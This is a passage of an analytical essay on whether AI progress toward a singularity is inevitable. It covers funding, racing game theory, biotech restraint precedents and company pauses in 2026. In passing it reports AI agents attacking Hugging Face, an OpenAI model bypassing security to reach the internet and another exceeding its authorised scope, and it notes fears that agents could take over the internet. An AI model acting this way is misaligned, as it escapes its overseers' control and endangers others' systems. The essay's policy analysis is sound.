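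By the time of the interview, OpenAI could not already have delayed AGI by five to ten years. It had withheld the details of GPT-4 in March 2023, 15 months earlier, so even if all progress towards AGI had stopped that day, the delay would have been 15 months. Counting from 2020, when by Chollet's account everyone still shared their results, the delay could hardly exceed four years. The claim makes more sense as a prediction that the field would stay on the wrong path for years to come.

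Chollet's figure of a five to ten year delay also requires AGI to be fairly distant. If AGI arrives in 2030, his figure implies that without OpenAI somebody would have built it between 2020 and 2025, which is very hard to believe. If it arrives in 2042, AI Impacts' median estimate for when machines can do every task, the date would otherwise have been between 2032 and 2037, which is at least possible. So anyone who expects AGI within a few years should reject Chollet's figure.

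Secrecy can't account for much of the delay if other developers catch up within months. Nearly all of it would have to come from people working on language models instead of something better, and results on Chollet's own tests count against this. Six months after the interview, o3 did well on the first ARC-AGI test, and he called the result a "surprising and important step-function increase" in a statement that Willison quotes. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports his view that rapid gains on ARC-AGI-3 would be real progress towards AGI. GPT-6 Astra had made such gains by September, so Afifi-Sabet's remark a month later that no language model had come close on the benchmark was out of date.

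Chollet could reply that these systems succeed because developers added other methods to language models, and that developers would have added them sooner without the hype. He may be right, but the same hype funded most of the computers on which developers tested those methods, and those computers would still be available if the field changed direction. The field may well have missed some good ideas because of OpenAI, but five to ten years seems much too high an estimate of the delay, and it is not clear that there was any net delay.

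### If revenue or investment fell

AI companies depend on investors who could change their minds. In late November, Mowshowitz wrote that the stock market had dropped so much that President Trump intervened to reinstate Jensen Huang as head of Nvidia.

If spending fell, research would slow by a smaller proportion, at least at first. If the rate of new results grows as the square root of effort, halving the effort cuts that rate by about 29%. Companies could also keep using the chips they already own. The world's AI compute now grows 3.3-fold a year, so a year's purchases add 2.3 times the existing stock. If purchases fell to half that level, the stock would still grow about 2.2-fold. But chips wear out and use a lot of electricity, and a company short of cash might have to switch some off.

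The effect would also depend on which source of funding was lost. If investors withdrew but customers kept paying, companies would probably protect their products and cut the research furthest from producing revenue. Arrow noted that a large corporation with many projects can insure itself, because a few successes pay for the failures, but this works only while the corporation can afford the failures. If customers stopped paying, investors would probably leave too, and the largest training runs would then be at risk.

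In Aghion and colleagues' model, if the expected value of AI falls, more of the early research should take place at universities. Some of the people companies laid off might return to universities and bring their former employers' secrets with them, and cheaper chips would let universities run larger experiments. Neural network research continued through an earlier shortage of commercial interest in the 1990s, when public institutions developed LSTM.

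But universities could take over only if they had money for salaries and computing. A slump would hurt them too, because they rely on companies for donated chips and for open models that cost tens of millions of dollars to train. Work like AlexNet would suffer least, while methods that prove useful only at great scale might have to wait until somebody could afford to test them.

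## Whether the singularity is inevitable

A slump would slow AI research without anybody intending it. People could also slow it on purpose, but those who call the singularity inevitable think any such attempt would fail. They argue that technology follows its own course, that rivals will build whatever one company or country refuses to build, and that nobody can withdraw knowledge after publishing it.

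### Technology that follows its own course

Kurzweil's argument from trends treats the growth of computing as something close to a law of nature, and he has called the singularity our "destiny". According to *Making AI Inevitable*, Vinge wrote in 1983 that people could be surer of the singularity than of the technical process that would lead to it. The idea is older than electronic computers. The historian Henry Adams based a "Law of Acceleration" on how quickly coal production was doubling, and in 1909 he expected progress to become a straight line to infinity by 2025.

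This argument leaves out the decisions that keep a trend going. Moore's law held for decades because companies kept paying for more research. A long trend shows that people kept choosing to continue it, which is good evidence about what they will choose next year, but it doesn't show that they couldn't stop.

*Making AI Inevitable*, by Mark Fisher and John Severini of Georgetown University, argues that the dispute is more about how history works than about the technology. Fisher and Severini think the two sides differ on three questions: whether a machine can be intelligent and how we would know, how long a stretch of history can support a forecast, and whether innovations will outgrow bottlenecks. In their view, science can't settle any of these, so it takes a sort of faith to be certain about all three, as anyone who calls the transformation certain must be. But sceptics also make assumptions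 about history. Modis treats the S-curve as the natural pattern of growth, and in 2005 he used one to predict that internet use would level off at about 72%. In the United States it is now about 92%.

Fisher and Severini seem right about inevitability, since no measurement could show that something *must* happen. They are less convincing about whether AI will soon transform society. Several forecasters moved their dates by years after METR examined Anthropic's data, which would not happen if the disagreement were purely philosophical.

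Their most practical point is that believing AGI is inevitable makes companies and governments hurry to build it first. If AGI does become inevitable, they write, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors believed it was.

### The argument from rivals

Suppose two AI companies each choose between racing ahead and waiting until they know how to make their systems safe. The table uses invented numbers to show what each outcome is worth to one company, and its rival faces the same choice.

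| | Rival waits | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company waits | 4 | 0 |
| Company races | 5 | 1 |

If the rival waits, racing earns the company 5 instead of 4. If the rival races, racing earns it 1 instead of 0. So both companies race and earn 1 each, although they would have earned 4 each if both had waited. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it is the logic behind Vinge's argument against bans.

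Now suppose that a company racing alone might lose control of what it builds, so that racing alone is worth only 3. The company would still race against a rival that races, but it would rather wait if the rival waits. Let p be the probability that the rival waits. The expected values are

Waiting: 4p

Racing: 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1

Waiting is better for a company if p, the probability that the other company waits, is greater than ½. This is called an assurance game, because each side holds back if it is sure enough that the other will too. Anyone who persuades the companies that the race is inevitable lowers p, and if p falls below ½, they race.

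Which game the companies are in depends partly on how bad they think a disaster would be. *The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, gave a chance of more than 10% that AI wipes out humanity within a decade. Geoffrey Hinton called 10% "not an unreasonable estimate", though he added that nobody knows how to make a sensible one. If a company values a disaster at 0, a 10% chance of it lowers the value of racing alone from 5 to 4.5, and the company still races. If it values a disaster at −20, the same 10% chance lowers the value to 2.5, and the company would rather wait if its rival did.

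Verification can help even in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the companies agree to wait for a year, and the table shows what each month is worth. A company that cheats gets 5 a month until its rival finds out, after which both race and it gets 1 a month. If the rival takes d months to find out, the cheat's total for the year is

5d + (12 − d) = 12 + 4d

Keeping the agreement is worth 48, so cheating from the start yields more only if it stays hidden for more than nine months. But a head start in self-improving AI could be decisive. If a company could win outright after two months of cheating, inspectors would have to catch it before then.

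### Restraint in biology

In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and several colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, in which researchers join genes from different organisms. They feared altered bacteria might spread disease. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most of the work could go ahead with precautions matched to the risk, but that the most dangerous experiments should wait. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976 and began to relax them within a few years.

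Asilomar is a better precedent for slowing a technology than for giving one up. It shows that scientists can agree to stop their research and keep to the agreement, but the general pause lasted only months, and the research soon gave rise to an industry.

Restraint on human cloning has lasted much longer. Scottish researchers announced Dolly the sheep in 1997 and published their method. Many countries have since banned cloning to produce a child, and no case has been confirmed, although Chinese researchers cloned monkeys in 2018. That year another Chinese scientist, He Jiankui, announced the birth of babies whose genes he had edited as embryos, which broke a similar norm. A court sent him to prison, and no wave of imitators followed.

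International agreements can fail when nobody checks that countries comply. The 1972 convention banning biological weapons had no system of inspections, and the Soviet Union joined it and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme.

AI differs from cloning mainly in how much people stand to gain from it. Cloning a child would not bring a company great profits or a country victory in war, whereas four companies are spending more than $700 billion this year, largely on AI. Unlike AI companies, the biologists of 1975 depended heavily on government grants, so the agency that wrote the guidelines could withhold money from anyone who ignored them. Cloning a person is also a single, recognisable act, while AI becomes more capable gradually, which makes it harder to agree where to stop.

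In one way AI should be easier to restrain than biological research. Only a few companies can train a leading model, and they need huge data centres to do it, while biologists can work in a small laboratory. However, inspectors who find a data centre can't tell from the outside what its chips are calculating.

### The pauses of 2026

In early 2026, competition seemed to be outweighing caution, as the prisoner's dilemma predicts. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped the pledge in February. It would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

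Attitudes to slowing down changed in the summer. In their July letter, "Pacing the Frontier", researchers asked governments only to prepare for a slowdown, but the letter showed each company that many of its rivals' staff would accept one. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) compared the industry to a motor race under a yellow flag, when all the drivers slow down because none may overtake. He admitted that the AI companies had no equivalent formal agreement.

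On 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed slowing AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). His first reason is that AI has improved drastically faster since the summer, mainly because it helps to build its successors. His second is that the Hugging Face attack showed what a group of misbehaving agents could do. He worries that within 6–12 months such a group could take over the entire internet. He says a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce those dangers.

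His plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, which some bank supervisors have at banks. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. The evaluators would make promises checkable, which the assurance game requires. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals.

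Altman, Musk and Hassabis said they agreed with Amodei. Later that month OpenAI paused the training of its most powerful models after one of them bypassed its security and gained unauthorised access to the internet. It then shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

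In November, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and the model's alignment (how well the model's behaviour matches what its developers intend). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If they are that close, Anthropic delayed with a smaller lead than its February policy seemed to require.

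It is unclear how much the delay will hurt Anthropic. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continues, which will make up some of the lost time, and that Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 other employees. A longer Chinese version of the article, *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, reports that Anthropic's share price rose 16% on the day of the announcement, less than two weeks after the company went public. It also quotes the Semafor editor Reed Albergotti, who thinks that going slower would help the companies financially because each new model costs far more than the last. If he is right, the companies have more to gain from waiting than the race metaphor suggests. Jensen Huang, whose company sells the chips, disagrees that the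 industry should slow down.

These events refute the claim that no company will ever slow down while its rivals keep going. They are much weaker evidence that companies would hold back for years, because each delay lasted weeks or months and the companies always meant to resume. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), published in January, Amodei called humanity's passage to powerful AI "inevitable", but said that belief in inevitable doom was false and self-fulfilling. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Because Amodei doesn't want to stop, we can't infer from Anthropic's actions whether stopping is feasible.

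Critics doubt that a company can both lead the race and slow it. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the field, but thinks a leading company can set an example of safety that others follow. Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this also encourages others to race towards superintelligence. He adds that a company could set an example from second place, as Amodei concedes.

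### Speed limits

Amodei also announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research meant to make later models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Amodei wants Congress to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

By Ord's proof, a fixed wait would rule out a singularity in the mathematician's sense, because each generation of AI would take at least 14 days. But progress could still be very fast. If each generation doubled the efficiency of AI software and the wait were the only delay, a 14-day wait would allow 26 doublings a year, a 67-million-fold improvement. A 90-day wait would limit an intelligence explosion far more, to four doublings a year, or a 16-fold improvement, provided every developer obeyed it.

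OpenAI proposes a limit on capability instead of time. *People must remain in control of the future*, also published on 30 November and written by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, calls for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. A developer would have to show that it had protections for one level before moving to the next. OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, so their figures are hard to compare. An agreement based on perplexity would be hard to verify until all laboratories used the same test.

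### The government response

President Trump rejected a slowdown within two days of Amodei's September essay. He holds that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026), and he called the warnings exaggerated (MPR News, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026). In the game's terms, he thinks racing alone is worth 5 and Amodei thinks it is worth much less, so more information about China's plans would not be enough to make them agree.

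The government has since done more than Trump's words suggest, but it has not limited the pace of AI development. In late September he and six companies signed an accord on internal controls, outside audits and oversight by company boards. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). In October he set up a task force, which told AI companies to report incidents (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). On 3 December the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026).

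The United States and China also agreed in September to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports. In November Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. They did not put this in writing, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and on the same trip Trump repeated his opposition to anything that would "control or stifle" the technology. The reporting channel could stop an accident from becoming a war, but it wouldn't let either country check what AI systems the other is training.

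If China didn't join, American companies could slow down together only until China caught up. Amodei says they are rarely more than 6–12 months ahead, so a joint pause of a year would probably use up the lead. The lead might shrink by less than the length of the pause, since Chinese developers learn from American models and would have fewer new ones to learn from. Amodei wants to preserve the lead by tightening limits on chip exports, but this may make China less willing to cooperate.

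American companies can't simply agree among themselves to slow down either, because an agreement between competitors might count as a cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal. A law would solve this problem and also bind companies that didn't volunteer. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* says that sweeping Democratic victories in the midterm elections and growing public concern have made safety legislation more likely.

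### Whether publication makes restraint harder

The third argument for inevitability is true but incomplete. A company can shut down a model it runs on its own computers, but it can't recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, or make researchers forget a method. But people often don't do things they know how to do. The Scottish team that cloned Dolly the sheep published its method, and that has not made human cloning inevitable.

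Publishing research makes restraint harder because it increases the number of developers who must hold back. Suppose each developer has a 95% chance of keeping to a limit, independently of the others. The chance that all of them comply is 81% if four developers can build a dangerous system, but 13% if forty can.

Better methods also make a limit based on chips less effective every year. Epoch AI's central estimate, which is uncertain, is that the compute needed for a fixed capability falls sixfold a year. At that rate, a training run that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 46 in three years, and some university departments already have that many. Secrecy would slow this down, but DeepSeek showed with R1 that others can sometimes match a secret method within months. A limit on large training runs can therefore delay powerful AI systems, and people would have to use that time to make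 the systems safe or find another way to control them.

Defenders of open inquiry reply that outsiders can't check research that is kept secret. This matters in an assurance game, where a company holds back only if it trusts its rivals to do the same. Secrecy undermines that trust, because a rival that says it has paused may be training in private. Amodei's account of the Hugging Face attack draws on METR's published investigation, and he expects published safety methods to spread to other companies. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* says the outside evaluators in his plan could publish their findings independently, with limited exceptions for confidentiality and security.

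Whether publication helps or harms restraint depends on what researchers publish. A faster training method helps everyone race, while a report of an accident or a test of a company's safety claims helps people decide whether to stop. Open weights both help and harm restraint, because they let a professor look for hidden faults in a model and let someone else remove its safeguards. For the most capable models, it seems better to publish the test results and share the weights only with outside evaluators. The public would then have to trust the evaluators, who could include university researchers with no model to sell.
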